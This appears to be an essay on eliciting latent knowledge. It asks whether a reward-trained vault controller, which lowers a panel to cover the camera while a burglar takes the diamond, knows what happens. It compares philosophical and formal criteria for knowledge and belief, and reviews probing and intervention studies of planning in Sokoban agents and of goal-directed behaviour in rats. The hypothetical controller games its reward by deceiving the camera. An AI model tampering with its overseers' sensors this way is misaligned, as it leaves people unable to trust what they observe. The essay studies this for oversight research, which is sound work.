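Both sides of the dispute accept that reliably producing a result is not enough for knowing how to produce it. In an example by the philosopher Katherine Hawley, Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks her smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but whenever Susie smokes, she taps on her cigarette pack without noticing, and the tapping annoys him. She can annoy Joe whenever she tries, yet she doesn't seem to know how to annoy him. The natural explanation is that she can't do it *intentionally*, because she is wrong about what works.

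The controller could be in a similar position. It reliably puts a diamond on camera, but whether it knows how to do so depends on whether it does so intentionally. On many accounts, acting intentionally requires a belief about the means. There is some reason to attribute such a belief to a controller that lowers the panel because it represents the coming picture, and much less reason to attribute one to a controller that has no such representation, even if it succeeds just as often.

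If we grant that the controller acts intentionally, with reward as its aim, then on Stanley and Williamson's view it knows that lowering the panel is a way for it to get the reward. A reporter might be able to pass this fact on to the owner. But lowering the panel earns the reward wherever the diamond is, so the owner still wouldn't learn where it is.

An intellectualist could credit the controller with more knowledge in a more complicated vault. If the panel came down only after a vent had opened, and the controller had to wait for the vent, its knowledge of a way to get the reward might include knowing that the vent has to be open. Knowledge of means can therefore cover intermediate results that the agent has to respond to, but it need not cover side effects that don't affect success.

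Intellectualists can easily ascribe even this much if they adopt a thin notion of belief. One reason to adopt it is that ball players who shift their gaze ahead of a ball in flight insist, when asked, that they watched it the whole time. To credit such players with true beliefs about what they do, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws on Robert Stalnaker's proposal that believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true. If we assume that the controller desires reward, its tendency to lower the panel is enough for it to believe that the panel brings reward. If we assume instead that it desires a safe diamond, the same tendency is enough for it to believe that the panel protects the diamond. Since the belief depends only on the tendency and the desire we assume, a reporter that looked inside the network might find only the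 connection from burglary to panel.

Julia Tanney thinks that ascriptions like these often add nothing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, she describes her puppy, Rasteau, who has learned to sit on command. Saying that he knows how to sit when told and saying that he knows that he should sit when told describe the same achievement, and nobody would infer from the second description that the dog grasps a proposition. She also argues that Stanley and Williamson still face the regress. If an agent has to grasp a proposition under a practical mode, we can ask whether it did so correctly, and what explains that. Saying that the grasping happens mechanically avoids the question, but in her view it no longer explains what is intelligent about the action. An engineer might reply that he wanted a mechanical explanation.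 Her point about the puppy still applies to the controller, because saying "it knows that the panel brings reward" doesn't show that the controller contains a separate fact for a reporter to find.

In the later debate, John Bengson and Marc Moffett hold that knowing how to do something requires both acquaintance with a way of doing it and a correct conception of that way. Swimming motions are a way to escape an avalanche, but a swimmer who has no idea what snow is does not know how to escape one. On their view, a controller that can lower a panel but has no conception of a camera would likewise not know how to deceive the camera. Stephen Hetherington reverses the traditional order and treats knowing *that* as an ability, for example to assert the fact, justify it and answer related questions. On his view, a controller that can only issue commands would lack most of what makes up knowledge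 of the diamond, and a reporter that gave it the ability to answer might create the knowledge instead of revealing it.

### Content without a statement

Some philosophers allow that a system's states or behaviour can have content even when nothing inside it amounts to a statement. In *Brainstorms* (1978), Daniel Dennett recalls a designer of chess programs who said a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none meant that it should get its queen out early. The attitude emerged from how the whole program worked.

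One could similarly say that the vault controller thinks it should lower the panel whenever there is a burglary. This would be true and would help a burglar plan, but it ascribes to the controller a view about what to *do*. To ascribe a view about what will *happen*, one would need more than the controller choosing the panel in every burglary. One would need some behaviour that the expected outcome explains better than the tendency to lower the panel does.

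Jerry Fodor replied to Dennett in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a program may well follow a rule it does not represent, but he denied that a thought could cause an action unless the thought's content was explicitly represented. A forecast has to meet something like Fodor's condition, because it must help cause the action. The attitude about the queen does not meet it, however well it predicts the program's moves.

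Ruth Millikan argues in "Pushmi-Pullyu Representations" (1995) that some representations describe a situation and direct a response at the same time. For example, a honeybee's dance indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there. The bees don't need to combine a belief about nectar with a separate desire for it, so Millikan regards such representations as more primitive than beliefs and desires.

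A signal in the controller that occurs during burglaries and triggers the panel could be a representation of this kind. It would mean something like "burglary, so lower the panel". Its descriptive part is about the present, so it gives the owner no forecast.

The signal's directive content might extend further, to the effects of lowering the panel. For Millikan, what a representation directs depends on the effects for which selection preserved it. If training can act as selection, the signal might direct the controller to get a diamond on camera. It might equally direct the controller to cover the lens or collect the reward, since lowering the panel always did all three. It is less likely to direct the controller to lose the diamond, because the loss added nothing to the reward. Even if the signal directs the controller to get a diamond on camera, it does not predict that one will appear,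 just as an order to close the door does not predict that somebody will close it.

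## Choosing a criterion for what the agent knows

The vault controller outputs only commands, so its owner can't find out what it knows by asking. The owner needs an *ascription*, a rule for saying what a system believes from its behaviour or internal workings. Researchers have proposed several that don't depend on a stated belief. They lead to conflicting answers to the owner's two questions, whether the lens will be covered and whether the diamond will be there.

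### What an internal state guarantees

Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, preferred the *situated-automata* approach, which analyses knowledge as a relation between the state of a machine and the state of its environment. He thought his field's usual criterion was too narrow, because it required a machine that knows a fact to store a sentence expressing it or be able to derive one from other stored sentences. On the situated-automata approach, a machine can know things without containing any sentences, which makes the approach promising for a network that turns sensor readings into commands.

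Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, state the definition exactly. A global state describes the environment together with the internal state of every component of the system. A component p knows a fact φ in global state s just in case

φ is true in every possible global state s′ in which p has the same internal state as in s.

In one of their examples, Alice and Bob share a communication line that may be down. Alice sends "Hello" and it arrives. Although the message wasn't about the line, Bob now knows that the line is up, because there is no possible state in which he has received a message over a dead line. Alice doesn't know this, since she would be in the same state if the message had been lost.

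The definition applies to the vault if we let it cover facts about how the night will end. During a burglary, the sensor readings put the network into a certain state, and the network lowers the panel. On every possible night when the network is in that state, the panel covers the lens and the burglar leaves with the diamond. So the controller knows that the lens will be covered and that the diamond will be gone.

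The owner hoped for this result, but it depends on which nights count as possible. Suppose a cat can set off the sensors in exactly the same way as a burglar. Then on some possible night the network is in the same state and the diamond stays on its pedestal. The controller therefore no longer knows that the diamond will be gone, even on a night when the burglar is real. Nothing inside the controller has changed, only the list of possible nights, which someone outside the controller has to supply.

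Fagin and colleagues show that the properties of knowledge in their sense depend on subtle assumptions about the system, such as whether its components ever forget. They also call this notion of knowledge external, meaning that a designer can use it to reason about a machine, but the machine can't use it to answer questions. A reporter would be in a similar position. It could detect that the network is in its burglary state, but to conclude that the diamond is missing it would need the list of possible nights, and an owner who had that list wouldn't need to ask the reporter.

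The definition also credits machines with facts that they have no practical way to use. Suppose the vault's computer stores a guard's encrypted note and the public key used to encrypt it. Only one message could have produced that encrypted text under that key, so the message is the same in every possible situation in which the computer stores both. By the definition, the computer knows what the note says, even though it lacks the private key and could not work out the contents in a reasonable time.

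Knowledge in this sense satisfies the axioms of S5, a standard logic of knowledge, under which anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. This makes the definition even more excessive, because a thermostat would know every theorem of arithmetic. Under S5 a component can also know only truths, so the definition cannot describe a controller that is mistaken about the panel.

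The approach suited its developers because they started from a specification, whereas the vault's owner starts with a controller that never had one. In *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) wanted to build machines with provable knowledge without storing formulas inside them. An overview of their work, *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, explains that the engineer first specifies the agent in a logic of knowledge, then compiles the specification into a digital machine that contains no symbolic expressions. The engineer has therefore already decided which facts matter and which situations can arise.

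### Knowledge as what brings about effective action

One way to exclude the encrypted note is to count as knowledge only what a system can act on. Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, tries to turn this idea into a test for any physical system. He had already found that a purely statistical definition could not distinguish raw sensor data from a useful model built from it.

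Flint starts with a computer that searches the sky for a satellite and has enough power to transmit to it only once. At first, the computer has about the same chance of success wherever the satellite is. Once it has gathered observations and settled on an estimate, it will do very well if the estimate is right and badly if it is wrong. Flint finds this counterintuitive because we think of knowledge as making an agent more flexible, while here gaining knowledge means committing to the world being a certain way.

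His test measures the commitment by "kidnapping" the agent. Let it run in one environment for a while, then move it suddenly to another, and compare its performance there with how it would have done if it had been there from the start. In symbols, the agent's knowledge of its first environment is the average, over many similar environments E, of

(performance in E from the start) − (performance in E after the kidnapping).

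*Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* illustrates this with two go-karts. One uses a camera to plan each turn. If we freeze the world as this kart enters a right turn and substitute a left turn, it takes the left turn worse than if it had seen that turn coming. This gap in performance shows that it had knowledge of the right turn. The simpler kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall, corrects a little and drives on. It takes the substituted turn exactly as it would have if the left turn had been there all along, so the gap is zero. The gap stays at zero even if this kart records everything on a hard drive that it never consults.

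In the vault, the result depends on when we start measuring. Suppose that just after the sensors register a burglary, someone jams the panel so that it can't reach the lens. The controller tries to lower the panel, the burglar takes the diamond, the camera shows an empty pedestal, and the reward is 0. But if the panel had been jammed all night, the sensor readings and the controller's actions would have been the same, so there is no gap. The controller has accumulated no knowledge during the night, like the kart that bumps into walls.

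If we count from the beginning of training, the gap in a vault with a jammed panel is 0.8. A controller trained there would have learned to close the door, which earns 0.8 on average, while the controller trained with a working panel earns 0 when it arrives. By this criterion, the controller trained with a working panel knows something about the panel and the lens, but still nothing about the diamond. In a vault where the panel also shuts the burglar out and keeps the diamond safe, it earns 1 by lowering the panel, as does a controller trained there, so there is no gap.

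Flint himself gives a counterexample to the test. A crew sailing along a coast draws an accurate map, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action depended on the map, so by this test there was no knowledge on board. Yet a visitor could have watched the crew draw it, and Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that the map was knowledge. He concludes that a definition should either cover unused knowledge or explain why it cannot exist.

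One reader objected that the same reasoning would apply to the kart with the hard drive, since someone could retrieve its recordings too, and suggested that the real difference is how much computation it takes to get from the record to a better decision. Another reader suggested that we credit the ship with knowledge because we expect the people who might find a map to be able to read it. Both replies make knowledge depend partly on who will read the record. That is acceptable for ELK, which provides a reader. If the controller's network happened to track the diamond as a by-product of something else, that information would be useless to the controller but very valuable to the owner, like the map on the sinking ship.

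John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered Flint with a related model from economics. A medieval smith would like to treat his iron differently depending on its composition. In the model, he chooses an action for every possible world, but he must act the same way in any two worlds he can't tell apart. If someone hands him a slip of paper with a different symbol for each kind of iron, he can treat each kind differently. An agent that acts differently in two worlds can therefore tell them apart, but one that acts the same way in both may either be unable to tell them apart or have no reason to treat them differently. Both explanations fit the controller equally well, since it lowers the panel whether the diamond is gone or safe.

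### Acting as if a claim were true

Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a paper on how to define deception by AI systems, needed a definition of belief that they could apply to systems whose statements they couldn't trust. Roughly, an agent believes a claim φ if it acts as it would on observing that φ is true, provided that φ makes a difference to what it does. Let a be the action that the agent actually takes, and let a(true) and a(false) be the actions it would take if it observed that φ was true or that it was false. Then the agent believes φ if

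a = a(true) and a(true) ≠ a(false).

The second condition prevents the agent from believing everything that is irrelevant to it. Together the two conditions also ensure that no agent believes a claim and its opposite at once.

The vault controller has no input that shows whether a claim φ is true, so we have to say what it would do if it had one. One way is to imagine retraining it with such an input. Suppose φ is the claim that the panel will cover the lens if it comes down. The retrained controller would lower the panel for a reward of 1 when the input showed that φ was true, and otherwise close the door for an average reward of 0.8. The actual controller lowers the panel, so by this criterion it believes that the panel will cover the lens.

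Another claim is that the diamond will be gone if the panel comes down. Lowering the panel earns 1 if this is true, and also earns 1 if it is false, because the diamond is then safe behind the panel. Closing the door earns 0.8 either way. The retrained controller would lower the panel whatever the signal showed, so the actual controller has no belief about the diamond.

These two results are more sensible than those from the first definition, but they depend only on behaviour and rewards. The definition therefore assigns the same beliefs to a controller that represents the coming picture and to one that goes straight from sensor readings to a panel. The retrained controller also differs from the one in the vault, because its weights would encode a lesson about jammed panels that the real controller never had.

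The definition also doesn't distinguish believing in an outcome from sensibly betting on it. Suppose the panel jams at random, without warning, and works on 79% of nights. Lowering it earns 0.79 on average and closing the door earns 0.8, so a well-trained controller closes the door. It would do the same if it observed that the panel was going to jam, so by the definition it believes that the panel will jam, even though the panel usually works. If the panel worked on 81% of nights, lowering it would be the best action, and a controller trained under those conditions would, by the definition, believe that the panel will work. The definition would give similarly wrong results for a gambler or an insurance buyer. To find out how likely an agent considers an outcome, one has to look at many choices with different stakes.

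### ARC's signs of knowledge

A wrong answer counts against a proposed solution to ELK only if the model knew better. To recognise such cases, Christiano and colleagues list seven features that together strongly suggest that it did. Some concern the question. It has to be plainly about something in the real world, which they call Z, and the right and wrong answers have to be far apart. Z must have observable effects that people roughly understand, and the model must understand how people use the relevant words. The rest concern how the model earns its low loss:

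- Z matters to the loss, so that the best output depends on Z and the outputs would compare very differently if Z had been different.
- Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with Z, and this correlation is a cause of the model's lower loss.
- On the particular input, the model's output does much better than it would have done if the wrong answer had been right, and it does so because of that same feature.

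The SmartVault's predictor is the sort of case they had in mind. A state that tracks tampering would reduce its errors. On the night in question, it predicted an image of a diamond, which would have been wrong if the burglar had not tampered with the camera.

The controller's knowledge of the diamond does not meet the first item on this list. The reward for lowering the panel doesn't depend on the diamond, so no feature that tracked the diamond could have lowered the loss. ARC's signs therefore give us no reason to say the controller knows what happens to the diamond.

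The fact that the lowered panel covers the lens comes closer to meeting the criterion. It matters a good deal to the loss, because the camera would have shown an empty pedestal if the panel had failed to cover the lens. But the panel covered the lens every time the controller lowered it in training, so the network had no reason to form a feature that varies with this fact. Without such a feature, there is nothing to correlate with the fact, and the other two items fail as well.

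The signs do appear in the vault whose panel jams on cold nights. There the temperature signal correlates with whether the panel would cover the lens tonight, and the controller gets extra reward by using that correlation. This satisfies the part of the list about the loss. But a direct connection from the temperature sensor to the door would satisfy it too, so a network can show these signs without containing a forecast.

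The requirement about language is harder for the controller to meet, because it has never been trained on text. It fits a language-model agent much better, since such an agent has learned from text how people talk about lenses and diamonds. Failing the requirement probably should not count against the controller. The requirement seems meant to rule out the excuse that the model misunderstood the question, and the controller could know about panels without knowing English.

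Christiano and colleagues don't offer the list as a definition. They say the signs aren't necessary for knowledge, and they don't know how to define the signs precisely or test for them in an arbitrary case. They also accept that someone might construct an example in which a model shows all seven signs but still doesn't seem to know. The list includes no rule for judging a controller that shows only some of the signs.

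### Watt's governor

The governor that James Watt fitted to his steam engines in the 1780s is a useful check on all of this, because almost nobody would say it makes forecasts. It keeps an engine running at a steady speed when its load changes. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. With less steam the engine slows, the arms sink, and the valve opens again.

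At a steady speed, and ignoring friction and the weight of the arms, the angle θ between an arm and the spindle satisfies

cos θ = g / (Lω²),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, L the length of the arm and ω the speed of the spindle in radians per second. (Below a certain speed the arms simply hang down.) The angle therefore carries exact information about how fast the engine is turning. But nothing in the governor computes what the speed will be if the valve closes. Watt's linkage simply closes the valve when closing it helps.

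Suppose the engine has just begun to run too fast and the arms have risen. If the load and the boiler pressure can't change, the governor knows, by the situated-automata definition, that the engine will slow down, because the engine then slows whenever the arms are in that position. The governor doesn't know this if the load might suddenly fall away.

Kidnapping gives a small positive result. When we move the governor from a fast engine to a slow one, its arms take a moment to sink, and meanwhile it keeps the slow engine short of steam. A governor that had been on the slow engine from the start wouldn't do this. So the governor has a trace of knowledge about how fast the first engine was running a moment ago. It has much more knowledge if we include Watt's design process in the comparison. If an engine somehow ran faster when its valve closed, Watt would have connected the linkage the other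 way round, because the ordinary governor would make that engine race out of control. Compared with the governor he would have built, the ordinary one knows that less steam slows the engine. Ward and colleagues' definition gives a similar result if we imagine Watt rebuilding the governor after observing whether less steam slows the engine.

This result raises a difficulty for the vault case. Counting the controller's training as part of its history is much like counting Watt's design work as part of the governor's history. The controller got its belief about the lens the same way the governor got its belief about steam.

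ARC's signs separate the present from the future more clearly, but they have to be applied with care. The engine's present speed affects how steadily it runs, the angle of the arms correlates with that speed, and the governor works because of that correlation. If we waive the requirement about language and treat unsteady running as the loss, the governor shows good signs of knowing how fast the engine is turning now. But the angle also correlates with the coming slowdown, because the raised arms cause it, so if that sort of correlation counts, the governor knows the future too.

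The controller's own commands raise the same difficulty. The controller leaves the panel up on a quiet night and lowers it during a burglary, so the command to lower the panel correlates perfectly with a covered lens. The command also earns the reward. If this were enough for knowledge, an agent would know the effects of every effective command it gave, and asking what it knows would amount to asking what it can do. It seems better to exclude correlations that exist only because the feature causes Z. The table follows this reading of ARC's signs and sets aside the requirement about language.

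| Criterion | Will the lens be covered? | Will the diamond be there? | Will the engine slow down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True whenever the machine is in this state | knows that it will | knows that it won't, unless false alarms are possible | knows that it will, if load and pressure are constant |
| Performance suffers after kidnapping | knows about the lens only if training counts | no knowledge | knows what steam does only if Watt's design work counts |
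| Acts as if the claim were true | believes that the panel will cover it | no belief | believes that less steam will slow it, if we imagine Watt rebuilding the governor |
| ARC's signs | no sign, unless some feature varies with it | no sign | no sign, except about its present speed |

### Which criterion to use

The choice of criterion depends on how the owner will use the answer. If she wants to prove that the vault is safe, and she has a reliable list of everything that can happen in it, the situated-automata definition is the right one. If she wants to predict how the controller will behave when someone changes the panel, she will learn more by kidnapping it in a simulation than from any theory of belief.

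A reporter needs a narrower criterion. It has only the network's internal states to work from, so if a criterion ascribes the same knowledge to a network with a forecast and to one without, the owner can't use it to judge whether a reporter would find anything. ARC's signs are the best of the four for this purpose, because they require a feature inside the network that plays a role in its success. They are still slightly too broad, because a temperature signal can play that role without standing for any future outcome, as in the cold nights example. Christiano himself has gone further than the list and asked that a reporter satisfy every reasonable way of ascribing knowledge, but someone would still have to decide which ways are reasonable.

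Only the situated-automata definition implies that the controller knows the diamond will be gone, and even that definition stops implying it if a cat can set off the alarm. This is poor support for attributing the knowledge to the controller. The network may still contain information about the diamond, because ARC's signs can miss information that never affects the reward, just as Flint's test misses the map on the ship. For instance, a sensor might register the weight on the pedestal, and some unit deep in the network might vary with that weight even though this serves no purpose. Someone would have to examine the network to find out whether such a unit exists.

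## Checking whether the agent forecasts after all

Researchers have two ways to test whether an agent forecasts. One is to search its internal activity for a state that represents a future outcome, then alter that state and see whether the agent acts differently. This has worked most clearly on agents that play a puzzle game. The other method, which comes from experiments on rats, uses only behaviour. Researchers change what an outcome is worth and see whether the agent still works for it.

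### An agent that plans without a world model

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the puzzle Sokoban with four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 board. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Their agent was a DRC, the network with internal loops that learned without a world model. Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the design in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). Before each move, the network passes the board through three layers three times. Each layer has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Bush and colleagues trained the agent by reward alone for 250 million moves. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for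 every move. The trained agent solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen in training.

Earlier work had found that such agents solve more levels if they first have to stand still for a few moves, as if they used the time to plan. But a large stock of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues set a stricter standard. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

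They guessed that the network would keep track of two facts about every square: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct values can only be known by watching the rest of the game.

Bush and colleagues looked for these facts with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a chosen fact from a network's internal states. The simplest probes took the 32 numbers for one square, computed a weighted sum for each of the five values, and picked the value with the highest sum. Others read a 3 × 3 block of squares. For comparison, they also trained baseline probes on the raw board instead of the network's activity.

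Most squares have the value "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. The F1 score avoids this problem. It runs from 0 to 1, and is high only if the probe finds most of the squares with a given value and seldom assigns that value wrongly. These are the scores for the four directions, from the network's second layer for boxes and its third for the agent:

| Fact | Squares the probe reads | F1 from the network | F1 from the raw board |
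|---|---|---|---|
| Next box push | 1 | 0.91–0.93 | 0–0.31 |
| Next box push | 3 × 3 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Agent's next arrival | 1 | 0.80–0.84 | 0–0.23 |
| Agent's next arrival | 3 × 3 | 0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |

The one-square baseline could hardly have done well, since its only input was whether that square held a wall, a box or a target. The 3 × 3 baseline is a fairer comparison, and the gap is still large. This gap means the network had already related each square to the rest of the board, which a simple classifier could not do from the nearby squares.

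Bush and colleagues then drew the probes' answers as arrows on the board and watched them change from pass to pass. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box. A few passes later they led it along a longer route that left the corridor open. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra passes, the arrows matched its later behaviour better and better.

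The amount of waiting the agent needed also fits a search. In some levels, it had to notice that an obvious first push would block a corridor that had another box at its far end. To solve at least half of these levels at each corridor length, it needed no waiting moves when the corridor was 2 squares long, one at 4 squares, two at 10, and three at 14.

### Changing the plan

So far this shows only that the plans predict what the agent does. To find out whether they also affect it, Bush and colleagues edited them. A probe's weights for a value k, such as "down", form a list of 32 numbers, w_k. If g is the list that a layer stores for a square, the edit is

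g′ = g + w_k,

which should make the network treat the square as having value k.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or long path, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short way. They then added "never" to the squares along the short way and the appropriate direction at the start of the long way. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way.

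| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe's directions | Agent's path: random directions | Box's route: probe's directions | Box's route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits of similar size changed the agent's path about 30% of the time, though the rate varied very widely between random directions. Some of the effect may therefore come from merely disturbing the short path, but edits along the probes' directions were far more effective at changing the agent's path.

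Results on another 200 levels make it less plausible that an edit of this kind is just a command to push a box in a given direction. In each level, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box waits at the far end. The agent normally fails every level because it pushes the near box straight onto the target, which seals the corridor, though it solves most of them if it has to stand still first. When Bush and colleagues added a single arrow to the second layer that stood for the agent stepping into the corridor later on, the agent usually pushed the near box out of the way and solved the level. The arrow did not specify that push, but the agent could take the later step only if it kept the corridor open.

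The plans and the benefit of waiting also appeared together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million moves for the first 50 million, and found that waiting helped reliably only in the copies whose plans the probes could read well. Waiting five moves let a DRC with nine layers and one pass solve an additional 5.3% of medium-difficulty levels, but a DRC with one layer and nine passes gained only 0.8%.

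They also report preliminary signs of planning in a ResNet, a stack of layers with no loops or memory of earlier moves. Its plans improved from layer to layer instead of from pass to pass. So an agent without memory, like the vault controller, can still forecast.

The arrows for boxes in these agents meet the definition of a forecast. They represent where the boxes will go, the network uses them to choose its moves, and nobody trained it to produce them. But the forecasts cover only the boxes and the agent's own path, both of which affect the reward. Earlier tests on a DRC showed no comparable trace of the blue tile, which didn't affect the reward.

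### How the network computes its plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in another DRC, whose plan the researchers could read without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means a box or the agent will leave that square in a certain direction, or in one of several.

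When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these 59 grids had carried over, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 grids reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of grids erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

The agent predicts through the connections between its grids. If a box is due to move right from one square, a connection raises the number for the square to its right, where the box would end up. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative numbers, which travel back along a route and remove it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned transition model. The agent learned this piece of a world model from reward alone, although it was designed to work without one. The researchers found the same kinds of connections in four other networks they trained separately.

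They also used this account to change what the agent could do. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but after they multiplied the strength of the route-extending connections by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level.

### Why a probe is not enough

A probe can succeed because of what it learned in its own training. Suppose engineers record the vault controller's activity on a thousand nights, note whether the lens was covered at closing time, and train a probe on these records. The probe will predict covered lenses perfectly, because every burglary ends with one. But the network only had to register the burglary, since the probe learned from the engineers' notes that a covered lens follows. A larger probe could compute much more complicated consequences from sensor readings that the network merely passed along.

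Small probes and baselines reduce this risk. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) avoids it by measuring the mutual information between summaries of a language model's internal states at different points in a text, which is how much knowing one summary reduces uncertainty about another. The network may also contain information about the future that it never uses, and measuring information alone cannot rule this out.

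Taufeeque and colleagues found a mild case of this in Sokoban, where the probes from earlier studies had given weight to grids that merely correlated with the plan. Edits based on a probe for the agent's path changed its next move as intended in 20.7% of cases, while edits to the grids that encoded the path succeeded in 53.2%. The difference was smaller for box movements, at 82.5% against 86.3%.

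*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses probes on language models' states at the end of a story's first sentence to predict which animal the models will mention in the second. By the paper's criterion, a feature is part of a plan only if it causally affects the word the model later chooses. The animal features did not seem to meet this criterion, and the paper concludes that the models were probably not planning.

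Interventions also have weaknesses. Bush and colleagues had less success when their edits were too strong, probably because these pushed the network into states that never occur in normal play. If the agent's behaviour changes after such an edit, the edit may only have broken something, so researchers need random edits for comparison and a specific prediction of what the agent will do.

### Robots trained end-to-end

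Researchers have begun to look for forecasts in robots too. A vision-language-action model takes in images and instructions and outputs a robot's actions, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains. Most of these models learn to imitate actions without explicitly modelling how actions change the world, according to *Dual-Stream Diffusion for World-Model Augmented Vision-Language-Action Model* (2025).

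In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes could recover changes in the robot's surroundings from OpenVLA's inner layers. They represented each state of the surroundings as a list of numbers and subtracted each list from the next to get the change. The probes did better on the inner layers than on the baseline, and there were hints that the information built up during training. They conclude that OpenVLA encodes an internal world model.

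That may be too strong. Much of what changes from one moment to the next is the position of the robot's arm, which the network is about to move, so a probe could predict a good part of the change from the command alone. The evidence would be more convincing if editing the predicted change made the robot choose a different action, as it did with the Sokoban agents.

*Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes another test, in which the part of a robot policy that encodes images is frozen and a world model is trained on its output. The paper takes success as a sign that the policy carries an implicit model of how the world changes. But the added world model would be a trained predictor, so it could succeed even if the policy doesn't forecast. The experiments are still to come. Some newer robot systems generate video of the future together with their actions, so they have a predictor to examine, much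 like the SmartVault's.

### When the search finds nothing

Bush and colleagues also tested whether their agent stores its plan as a list of its next ten moves. The probes for this read a whole layer at once and had 64 times as many weights as those for a single square, but they did only slightly better than probes that read the raw board. The agent stores its plan square by square instead, so anyone who had run only this test might have concluded that it doesn't plan.

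The same thing nearly happened in a simplified Pac-Man. A probe for the agent's approach to each square had little success. Limiting the probe to the next 16 moves worked better, but Bush and colleagues suspect that even the 16-move version only correlates with what the agent represents, because the agent often seems to plan as far as some target, such as a power pill, rather than a fixed number of moves ahead.

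In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) show how much the results depend on the initial guess about what to probe for. They gave AI systems the Sokoban question and a trained network, but no web access, and counted how many of 11 published findings each system rediscovered. Groups of AI agents in Station, their research environment, recovered 8.33 on average, or 75.8%. Other systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%, apparently because they chose unsuitable facts to probe for early on. Even the agents in Station missed that the network searches from both ends.

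A failed search is evidence only that the network doesn't store a particular fact in a particular form and place. The evidence against a forecast gets stronger as researchers try more forms. A complete account of a network's weights could rule a forecast out, but Taufeeque and colleagues lacked one even for their small Sokoban network, where they could find no pattern in 21 of the 96 grids.

### Making the reward worthless

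Psychologists who study rats have a similar problem to the vault's owner, because a rat can't say what it expects either. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment that avoided this problem. Rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind for free. Away from the lever, the experimenters made some rats ill after eating the earned pellets and others ill after eating the free ones. When the rats returned to the lever, those that had come to dislike the earned pellets pressed it less than the others did. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone could not explain the difference.

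During the test, pressing produced no food, so a rat that pressed less had never experienced a press followed by bad food. It had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are now bad. The review *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes animals as performing such actions with a representation of the goal in memory, and habits without one. This contrast is more specific than Ryle's contrast between habits and skills.

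Practice can remove the effect of devaluation. Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed less after the food lost its value if they had earned it with 100 presses, but not if they had earned it with 500. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* notes that many studies have replicated this effect of overtraining.

How much practice it takes for animals to become insensitive to a reward's loss of value depends on the procedure. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the cage to announce each trial. The 13 rats were still sensitive to the loss of value after one session (p < 0.05), but soon lost this sensitivity. Normal mice in *Male DAT Val559 Mice Exhibit Compulsive Behavior under Devalued Reward Conditions* stayed sensitive even when they trained on a reward schedule meant to produce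 habits, though less so than on a schedule meant to prevent them.

Many experimenters now devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice could drink either the flavour they had worked for or another flavour for 45 minutes. Briefly trained mice pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for. But a full animal may press any lever less, so a choice between two levers is a better test. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* used two levers that had produced different foods but no longer produced any. In the first five minutes, all three groups of rats pressed less on the lever whose food had lost its value (p < 0.001).

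*Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* expresses such a choice as a devaluation index,

(V − D) / (V + D),

where V is the number of presses on the lever whose food is still valued and D the number on the other. A rat that presses 90 times on one and 30 times on the other scores 0.5.

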